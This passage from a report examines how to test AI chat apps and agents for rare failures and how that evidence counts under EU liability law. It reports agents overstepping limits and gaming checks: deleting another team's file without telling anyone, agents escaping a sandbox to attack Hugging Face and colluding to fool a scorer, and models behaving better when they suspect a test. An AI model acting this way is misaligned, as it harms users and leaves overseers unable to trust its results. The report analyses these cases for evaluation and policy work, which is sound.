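| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 million |

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the provider needs about 300,000 conversations if none fail, or about 474,000 if one does.

Running twenty separate tests also makes a lucky pass more likely. If the app were just over the limit in all twenty uses, it would pass at least one test by chance about 64 per cent of the time. To keep that probability below 5 per cent, the provider would have to double each sample, for a total of 12 million.

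A computer can generate millions of conversations, but the answers still have to be marked. At two minutes an answer, a pharmacist would need 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, to mark 300,000 of them. A second AI model can mark them faster and pass the doubtful ones to the pharmacist. This works well if the marker's mistakes are unrelated to the app's. If both models wrongly classify a dangerous combination of drugs as safe, the marker will approve the app's dangerous answers about it, however large the sample.

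The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble what users ask. A provider could reach 300,000 conversations by asking 3,000 questions a hundred times each. But if the app always fails on certain questions and never on others, the repeats add no information, and the provider can claim only a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, as if it had tested 3,000 conversations. The studies of how people use chat apps can help a provider decide which uses to sample.

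### Why a good average can hide a dangerous use

Suppose that 1 per cent of an app's conversations concern one use, that the app fails in 10 per cent of them, and that it never fails at anything else. Its overall failure rate is:

1% × 10% = 0.1%

A provider can truthfully advertise a 99.9 per cent pass rate even if the model gives a bad answer one time in ten to people who depend on it for a particular use.

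A random sample contains very few questions on rarer topics. If one medicine question in 10,000 concerned blood thinners and painkillers, a test of 300,000 medicine questions would contain about 30 of them. Even if the app answered all 30 correctly, it could still be wrong about this combination nearly 10 per cent of the time. The provider therefore has to include dangerous topics in its tests far more often than users ask about them. To estimate the failure rate for the whole app, it can then weight the results by how common each topic is.

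Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. Refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, look similar for requests about self-harm (97.8 per cent) and requests for hateful or toxic content (95.1 per cent). But in a collection of real chats, self-harm made up 5 in every 10,000 requests and hateful content 14, so the model would fail on self-harm about once in 90,000 requests of any kind and on hateful content about once in 15,000.

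The calculation estimates how often users will meet a failure, but not how much harm each failure does. One bad conversation about self-harm can be fatal, while a hateful limerick would do many people little harm. Refusal is also a poor measure of safety here, because the calculation counts a curt refusal to someone in despair as a success.

### Health advice and the people who follow it

Researchers have studied health more thoroughly than any other risky everyday use. *HealthBench*, published in 2025 by Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. A group of 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries helped write more than 48,000 criteria for marking the replies. A criterion might award points for advising someone to call an ambulance, or deduct them for an unsafe suggestion. A language model checks each reply against the criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4o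 scored 32 per cent and its later model o3 scored 60 per cent.

HealthBench is closer to real use than a multiple-choice medical exam, and doctors decided what a good reply should contain. But a safe reply can lose points for leaving out useful detail, so a score of 60 per cent does not mean that 40 per cent of the replies were dangerous. To support the claim about injuries, a provider would need a separate count of replies that could hurt someone. Even if none of the 5,000 replies could, the rule of three would support only a claim that fewer than about 1 in 1,700 replies could hurt someone.

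Asking a model a set of questions doesn't show what people do with its answers. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that measured this. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

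When the researchers gave the situations directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People working with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the group without them. Users often left out important symptoms and did not always pick up the right suggestion when the model made it. Tests with simulated patients, which developers often use because they are cheap, did not predict these failures.

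A good exam score is therefore no evidence that a provider's app makes patients safer. But the trial's participants were not ill, and people in real pain may describe their symptoms more carefully, or panic and describe them worse. The trial also used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. A provider that believes its current app does better could repeat the trial with it.

The same design could supply the missing figure in Case A. Researchers cannot ethically let anyone swallow a dangerous combination, but they can show people a wrong answer in a realistic chat and ask what they would do next, such as take the tablets or ring a pharmacist.

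### Self-harm in real conversations

Providers, unlike outside researchers, can study what their users actually write. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. At the message volume OpenAI counted in June 2025, 0.05 per cent comes to about 1.3 million messages a day.

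OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to its automated marking, the new version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91 per cent of them, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose the test conversations to be hard, the remaining 9 per cent does not show how often real conversations about suicide go wrong. Estimating that would require a random sample of real conversations.

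OpenAI wrote the standard of good behaviour with help from mental health professionals. Clinicians who marked the same reply agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If experts disagree about a quarter of the replies, no marking scheme can establish a failure rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for that broad standard. Testers could establish much lower rates by asking a question on which experts rarely disagree, such as whether the app encouraged the user to die.

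Measurements on real conversations avoid the need to guess what people will ask, but outsiders cannot easily check them. The provider picks the categories to measure and writes the software that searches for them, and if it let others repeat the work, it would have to protect very private conversations. An independent auditor could examine a random sample of the conversations under strict confidentiality.

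### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are too rare for any test of practical size to catch. Jones, Tong and colleagues, a team led by Anthropic researchers, proposed a way around this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each question, they estimate the probability that the model would give a bad answer, rather than waiting for one to appear.

Suppose a model answers 999 of 1,000 questions about medicines with almost no risk, but gives a dangerous answer to the remaining question once in every 100 attempts. Asking each question once would miss the problem 99 times in 100, but measuring the probability of a dangerous answer to each question would reveal it.

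The researchers then look at the riskiest questions in the sample. The highest probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows, so they can extend the trend to the much larger number of questions users will ask after release. They tested such forecasts on up to a thousand times as many questions as they had used to make them.

Forecasting from a few thousand questions takes far less testing than running 6 million conversations, but it also assumes that users' questions will come from the same mix as the sample. If the testers included no questions about blood thinners, the forecast may not reflect that danger at all. Forecasts are therefore better for estimating how bad the worst cases of a known problem might be than for discovering a new one.

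### Agents that take shortcuts

An agent can do harm without giving a wrong answer, as in Case B, where it deleted the only copy of a man's family photographs. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

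One example resembles Case B. Testers asked an agent to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 per cent, four models that anyone can download ranged from 16.6 to 44.1 per cent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent.

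The spread from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent is strong evidence that developers can make agents far less prone to this than the worst models are. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence of a real difference between models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which Faisal gives as 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, probably overlaps with those of several models with similar rates. The 0.8 per cent figure is not an estimate of the chance that an agent will wreck a customer's files, because Gray Swan's staff wrote the 25 scenarios, which are not a random sample of what people ask agents to do.

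The ranking of models also depends on which danger is tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest on tests with instructions planted in web pages and documents. A buyer who wants an agent to read incoming email would rank the models differently from one who wants it to tidy a disk.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data, which makes the scores harder to inflate but also harder for others to reproduce. It pays for the public tests itself, although it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

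Cheating can also make evaluations unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and about 1,200 of them exchanged messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A high score from such an agent is very weak evidence until someone has read the record of how the agent got it. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, and if they behave better when they do, they will look safer in the test than they are with real users.

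### Incident reports

After a model's release, people report what went wrong. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects public complaints about AI agents and had published 3,607 of them, including 622 that involved destructive actions such as deleting files. An AI model classified the reports and rated 121, or 3.4 per cent, as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the incidents.

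The collection cannot yield a failure rate, because it doesn't record how many times people used agents without trouble. The 622 destructive actions would be alarming if agents had carried out a million tasks, but very rare if they had carried out ten billion. The 3.4 per cent is a share of complaints, not of uses. People also report selectively. The published reports come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and from two online forums with a technical readership, and the man who lost his photographs would probably not post on any of them.

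Such reports are good for finding kinds of failure that testers had not thought of. A provider that reads 622 accounts of lost files can write new tests from them. Medical harm is harder to collect reports on, because a patient who bleeds after following a model's advice may never connect the two, and the hospital has no reason to ask. Doctors and pharmacists could ask patients whether they have used a model for medical advice, as they already ask what other medicines they take, and providers could make it easy to report a harmful answer within the app.

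### Evidence for the painkiller question

For Case A, the provider would need to test the app as the woman used it, with the same version of the model, the same filters and the same standing instructions. A result for the bare model, or for the version before last, would not be enough. The evidence would have to include:

1. **A broad sample of medicine questions.** The provider draws them from real conversations and removes anything that identifies the users. To support the claim of one dangerous answer in 5,000, it needs 15,000 without a failure.
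2. **A separate sample on the known danger.** To show that the app approves a common blood thinner with a common painkiller less than once in 1,000 times, it needs 3,000 flawless answers. The questions should include brand names and spelling mistakes, and some should mention the blood thinner several messages before the painkiller.
3. **Marking by pharmacists.** They agree beforehand what counts as dangerous, and at least two of them mark the same answers independently, so that the provider can report how often they differ.
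4. **A trial of users.** It shows how many people would take the tablets after a wrong answer, and how many would understand a correct warning.
5. **A count of needless refusals.** Otherwise an app that sends every question to a pharmacist would pass with a perfect record.
6. **Checks after release.** The provider marks a fresh random sample every month and repeats the other tests whenever it changes the model.

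A company with hundreds of millions of users could do all of this. Two pharmacists could mark the sample on the known danger in a few weeks each.

An app that passed could still injure the woman. Suppose it gives the dangerous answer once in 10,000 times. It would have about a three in four chance of getting through the 3,000 questions without a failure, and the provider's claim of less than one in 1,000 would be true. If people asked the question a million times a year, about 100 of them would get the dangerous answer. More testing could lower the limit the provider can claim, but never to zero.

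Other gaps would remain however large the sample, because tests before release cannot include conversations people have not yet had. After a year of good answers, users may trust an app more and check it less, so the share who act on a wrong answer may rise even if the app gets no worse. They may also start using it for something new. If a regulator approves a new blood thinner the month after the tests end, the provider will not know how the app handles questions about it until someone asks.

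## How would that evidence count in court?

The woman in Case A, who bled after a chat app approved a painkiller, would not have to run any of those tests herself. Under Article 10(1) of the Directive, she must prove her injury, a defect in the app and the causal link between them, to the standard of proof that her national courts use. Hospital records prove the injury, and the wrong answer is probably still in her account. But a single answer does not show how often the app makes this mistake, and the provider holds nearly all the evidence about that.

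### Opening the provider's records

Under Article 9, she can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence once she has made her claim plausible. The saved conversation, the hospital records and a pharmacist's statement that the combination is dangerous should be enough. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026*, a guide whose EU chapter comes from lawyers at Freshfields, lists design documents, source code, training data and test reports as evidence that courts could order. The most useful evidence for her would be the provider's tests on medicine questions, earlier complaints about the same combination, and any internal discussion about adding a check for drug interactions.

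Recital 42 covers documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A court could therefore order the provider to find past conversations about blood thinners and painkillers and count how many of the answers contained a warning, even if it had never sorted them. The recital does not mention new experiments, so a court probably could not use Article 9 to make the provider run new ones. The woman's own expert could ask the app the question a few thousand times, but only if the version she used is still available.

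Courts may order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate. They must also consider third parties, such as the users whose conversations the provider would have to search, and they can protect trade secrets by having documents redacted or limiting who attends a hearing. The provider can request evidence too, such as the woman's earlier conversations, to see whether the app had already warned her about painkillers. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so she may find it easier to get an outside evaluator's report from the provider, if it has a copy, than from the evaluator.

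These rules help only people who claim under the Directive. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have given similar help to people suing over carelessness. As *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains, courts would have presumed that a provider had breached its duty of care if it ignored a disclosure order. The Commission withdrew the proposal, so these claimants depend on national rules, as does the company in Case D.

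### When a court presumes a defect

If the provider fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the app is defective. The provider may rebut the presumption, but it would need the kind of evidence it withheld. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) warns that producing records in a form that is hard to access or understand can also trigger the presumption.

The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. For a chat app, such use includes asking about medicines. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. That example fits a chat app poorly, because the app gives different answers to the same question and a wrong answer about medicines usually looks like a right one.

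Under the malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence cases, a claimant could point to behaviour that resembles a crime or violates clear safety expectations. A chatbot would meet both tests if it urged a user to kill himself or confirmed a psychotic user's delusions. Ramakrishnan reasons that such behaviour is itself strong evidence that the developer skipped a precaution or knew about the risk.

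Case A is harder. A pharmacist who made this mistake would be careless rather than criminal, so the woman would have to rely on the test of clear expectations. She can argue that nobody expects a plain yes to a combination that any pharmacist would reject. The provider can reply that "obvious" must mean obvious to ordinary people, and that this error took an expert to spot. The Directive does not specify whose view counts.

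Much also depends on what evidence the provider may use to rebut the presumption. The maker of an exploding bottle could not rebut it by proving that its other bottles are intact. If a court treats the wrong answer like the bottle, the app's good record is also irrelevant, and the provider pays for every serious error that counts as obvious. If the court judges the app as a whole, the presumption only requires the provider to prove how often the app gets this question right. Judging the whole app seems better for errors of fact, because the provider has data that the woman lacks. It would be too lenient towards an app that encouraged suicide, since doing so rarely would not make it acceptable.

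#### Complexity and likelihood

Under Article 10(4), a claimant who still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, has to show only that a defect is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of complexity. Under the same recital, she need not explain the AI system's characteristics or prove the difficulties, though she must give arguments for them. She could quote the European Commission's acknowledgement, on its *AI Act* page, that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision.

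The provider has a good answer in Case A. Measuring how often the model errs doesn't require knowing why it erred, so if the provider has disclosed clear test results, the remaining difficulty may not be excessive. The rule is more useful if the tests never covered her question, or if the provider has retired the version she used.

Under this rule, the claimant must still show that a defect is likely, so Freshfields goes too far in calling it a de facto reversal of the burden of proof. The recital describes the rule as a way of avoiding a reversal. The rule changes more in countries where courts normally demand a high degree of probability than in Ireland, where courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities.

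Courts can't use a presumption to decide how safe a chat app has to be. Julia Smakman of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, makes this point in an article for the think tank CEPA, using a fictional claimant whose mental health collapses after months with a chatbot. He can get technical information from the company and may get help with the burden of proof. He could still struggle to show that the chatbot fell below the expected standard, because chatbots are too new for courts to have set one.

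The causal link is easier to prove. Once the woman has proved the defect, the court must presume the link if her injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, and bleeding is the typical result of combining these medicines. The provider could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that she had taken the tablets before she asked.

### Safety rules and paperwork

A product can also be defective because it breaks a safety law. Under the second half of Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires, regardless of what the public expects. Article 7(2)(f) requires courts to consider relevant product safety requirements in every case. Under Article 10(2)(b), a court must presume a defect if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered".

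Recital 46 mentions the General Product Safety Regulation, which requires businesses to sell consumers only safe products. The regulation may not cover a chat app, because its definition of a product does not name software. Even if it does cover the app, to show a breach the woman would have to prove that the app was unsafe, so the presumption would help her little.

#### The duties on general-purpose models

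The AI Act is more specific. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Article 53, which requires providers to supply documentation to integrators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties would not protect a patient from bleeding. Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. These providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks.

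These duties apply to the model behind a chat app because, according to the European Commission's *QA Commissione UE General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider normally places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and offers that system to others. The question is whether Article 55 sets a product safety requirement or only regulates how the provider works.

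The case for treating Article 55 as a safety requirement starts from its purpose. Recital 110, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces, lists serious consequences for public health and safety among the systemic risks. Freshfields places the robustness and cybersecurity duties it finds in Article 55 among the rules that shape the product itself. A model is likely to be less safe if its provider never looked for dangerous behaviour, or found it and did nothing, than if the provider met these duties.

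The opposing argument is that Article 10(2)(b) concerns whether the product complies, while Article 55 mostly sets duties for the company. Freshfields doubts that breaching such process duties, which it says include documentation and risk management, makes a product defective. Chambers, written by lawyers at the same firm, likewise says a breach of purely formal requirements will typically not be enough. But Freshfields also gives a missing risk management system as an example of a breach that could trigger the presumption.

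In Case A, the woman's claim would probably fail on either reading. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is one that comes from the advanced abilities of the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely. Approving a dangerous pair of tablets takes no advanced capability, and weaker models may do it more often, so she was not harmed by the kind of risk that Article 55 addresses. Someone who lost private files in a cyberattack by a model would have a better argument, because adversarial testing looks for dangerous hacking ability.

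The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is further from being a safety requirement. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that providers may follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, but can also show this in other ways. Breaking the Code therefore does not in itself break a mandatory rule. Parts of the Code concern only how a company is organised, such as the commitment examined in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), under which providers must decide who inside the company oversees, owns, monitors and checks risks. A court could still use the Code's testing commitments as evidence of what providers can reasonably do.

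#### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties until at least December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the regulation did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

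The delay matters more in Case C, where a symptom checker mistook a heart attack for indigestion. If the app is high-risk, the AI Act will require it to log its operation automatically. Companies must keep these logs for at least six months, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes them as evidence that claimants previously lacked. Under recital 46, a court presumes a defect if a log required by law is missing. The patient cannot use that presumption until the logging duty applies, and the duty will not cover an app already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly. Before the duty applies, he would have to rely on medical device law, if it covers the app.

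The amendments also created a rule that suits open-ended products unusually well, because legislators could write it by specifying a harm, without knowing the product's purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that can produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. It concerns what the product does, so a court could readily treat it as a safety requirement. Someone who developed diagnosed depression after a chat app produced such images of her could then ask for the presumption.

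Under Article 7(2)(g), courts must consider recalls and other safety interventions by authorities or companies. The amendments give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, power over most chat apps whose provider also made the model. The AI Office must publish its non-compliance decisions, with the company's name, and claimants could cite them. Under recital 34, an intervention does not by itself create a presumption of defect. This also applies when a provider voluntarily withdraws a faulty version, which is sensible because providers would otherwise hesitate to do so.

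### Does passing a standard help?

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. Harmonised standards are technical standards adopted at the Commission's request and referenced in the EU's Official Journal. Until one exists for general-purpose models, providers can use the Code of Practice to show compliance, according to Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

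That presumption concerns the AI Act. The Directive has no rule that a product is safe because it passed a standard. A manufacturer is exempt from liability if a defect is due to compliance with legal requirements, but a voluntary standard is not a legal requirement. A standard that set a minimum also would not prevent a provider from doing better. If the app passed a broad standard on medicines, the woman could still show that it often failed on her combination of medicines.

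American courts take a similar view. *Operational Agency* notes that complying with regulations is evidence that a product is not defective, but following industry practice is not conclusive. It cites *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, in which the court warned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

Passing a good standard would still help a provider considerably, because judges who lack a settled measure of safety will welcome a published one. A standard that covered only how to sample questions and mark answers would make two providers' results comparable but leave the court to decide what error rate was acceptable. One that set maximum rates for particular dangers, such as wrong doses, would give the court a limit to apply, and a provider whose model exceeded it would find the model hard to defend.

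### Defects nobody could have discovered

Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. Because a hosted chat app stays under its provider's control, the relevant knowledge includes what emerged after launch. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, and may introduce new exclusions for specific types of product.

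The defence hardly fits Case A. Pharmacists know the drug interaction, and a provider can discover the app's error by asking it the question often enough. That might take 50,000 attempts, but the defence depends on whether discovery was possible, not on how much testing it required. A provider could also argue that nobody can predict which conversation will go wrong, but the judge in *A v National Blood Authority* rejected a similar argument because the blood service knew of the general risk.

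*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) mentions a reading of the Commission's proposal under which a chatbot's unpredictable reasoning would be beyond the manufacturer's control. The final Directive's rules on updates and unexpected behaviour leave little room for that reading. Developers in the United States do not seem to rely on unpredictability either. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had answered a claim about its model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

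The defence could work for a new kind of failure, such as a method of manipulating agents that no researcher had yet described. It would last only until someone published the method, after which the provider would have to respond.

### What a provider's own tests prove

Both sides in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the American suit over a teenager's suicide, cite the company's testing. OpenAI says it tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed. The parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. In a negligence claim, the court's view of whether the company was careful could depend on which account it accepts.

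Under the Directive, test results matter for what they show about the product. A provider can be liable for a defect even if it tested carefully, and hasty testing does not by itself make a product defective. A provider whose tests show 3,000 correct answers on the woman's combination has strong evidence against a defect. If its own test found one dangerous answer in 50, she could win her case with the report. A report dated before her injury would also undermine any claim that nobody could have discovered the problem, and would raise the question of why the provider had not supplied an update.

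Her expert would examine who marked the answers. If a second AI model marked them, it may have made the same mistakes as the app. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, on one set of tasks, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The provider would have a stronger case if pharmacists had checked a sample.

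Reports by independent assessors should carry more weight than the provider's own, but a court would ask how independent the assessors are. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the evaluation organisations, and that some staff may still hold shares in those companies. His example is METR, a non-profit evaluator with several employees who came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Evaluators also need the companies' permission to study their unreleased models. For the same reasons, claimants may find few experts willing to testify for them. A court-appointed expert with access to the disclosed records could reduce that problem.

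### Does liability discourage testing?

A provider may prefer not to run a test if a bad result could lose it a case. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the main weaknesses of using liability to govern AI. A company that investigates its product can cite the investigation as proof of care, but it also gives claimants evidence that the product causes harm and that the company knew. In the United States, that knowledge can lead to punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the company. Lawyers have long seen the same pattern with toxic chemicals. Ramakrishnan finds it more worrying for AI because society depends on developers to discover the risks.

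The Directive weakens this incentive. It provides for compensation, not punishment, so proof that the provider knew adds less to the damages. Ignorance does not protect the provider, since courts judge discoverability by the best knowledge available to anyone. A provider without tests also has no evidence to rebut a presumption. In Case A, the woman's expert might get three dangerous answers from 1,000 attempts, and a provider that had never tested the question could offer only general assurances in reply.

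Providers still have some incentive not to test. A provider cannot disclose the results of a test it never ran, and the presumptions apply only when someone sues. Suppose an untested app injures 100 people a year and only two of them connect the injury with the app and bring a claim. Compensating those two may cost the provider far less than a test report that would alert the other 98.

Ramakrishnan adds that liability can favour riskier ways of releasing a model. If a provider hosts its model, its logs can show that the model caused the harm. If it lets people download the model, victims may never be able to prove which model was involved. He thinks strict liability makes this worse, because a negligence rule would at least count the choice of a riskier release against the provider. His objection applies to the Directive, which imposes strict liability, although a provider that publishes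 a model commercially is still liable to victims who can trace the harm to that model.

He suggests that legislators could make developers pay extra damages if they did not look for the harm or did not hire independent evaluators. He doubts that any such change would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt. Article 55 of the AI Act already requires this in the EU, but only for the most capable models and only for systemic risks. It does not clearly oblige the provider in Case A to test its app with questions about blood thinners. For ordinary dangers like that one, the EU still relies mainly on providers' fear of facing a claimant without test results of their own.
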